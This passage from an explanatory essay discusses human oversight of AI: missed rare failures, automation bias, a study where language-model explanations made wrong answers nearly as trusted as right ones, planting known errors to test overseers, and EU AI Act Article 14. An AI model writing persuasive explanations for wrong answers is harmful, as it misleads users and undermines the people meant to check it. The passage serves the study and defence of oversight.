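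People also miss more failures when failures are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in images that resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. An expert who checks random outputs of a good model also sees few failures, and in that setting the rare failures matter most. One remedy is to mix known failures into the expert's cases, as airport scanning software does when it inserts images of weapons into real scans. This keeps the expert alert and measures how many failures they miss.

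### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Explanations meant to help people check an answer can also persuade them to accept a wrong one. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong, with explanations that a language model had written to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and reported what that trust was based on.

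In about 65% of responses, participants said they based their trust mainly on the explanation. Among these, wrong answers received an average rating of 4.53 and right ones 4.59, a difference that could easily be chance. The near tie is somewhat misleading, because people who recognised a wrong answer would often have credited their own knowledge and so would not be in this group. Over all responses, right answers scored 0.37 points higher, a real but small difference on a seven-point scale.

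People were somewhat protected from wrong answers when they relied on what they already knew, rating right answers at 5.76 and wrong ones at 4.47. The gap was similar on easy questions, but on hard ones people trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. The same happened in biology and medicine, where wrong answers averaged 5.10 and right ones 4.76. The most convincing explanations tended to read like an expert's, combining a neutral tone with citations and statistics.

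The participants were not professionals, and they rated their trust instead of making decisions with consequences. A radiologist would probably resist a bad explanation of an ordinary X-ray much better. But a robustness search looks for inputs close to the border between two answers, where a radiologist's knowledge helps least. The study also had far more wrong answers than a good model would give, and average trust fell slightly during the session, from 4.9 to 4.5. People would have less reason to become suspicious of a model that is nearly always right.

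The simplest protection is to ask the expert for a label before showing the model's answer. This adds no work when the expert is labelling stored counterexamples, but it is harder in a hospital, where the system is meant to give the doctor an answer quickly. A compromise is to withhold the model's answer in a random sample of cases and measure how often seeing it changes the doctor's decision for the worse.

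Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that EU legislators agreed in 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The article sets no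 minimum for how many errors an overseer has to catch, so an organisation that wants to know how many its overseers catch will have to test them by planting errors.
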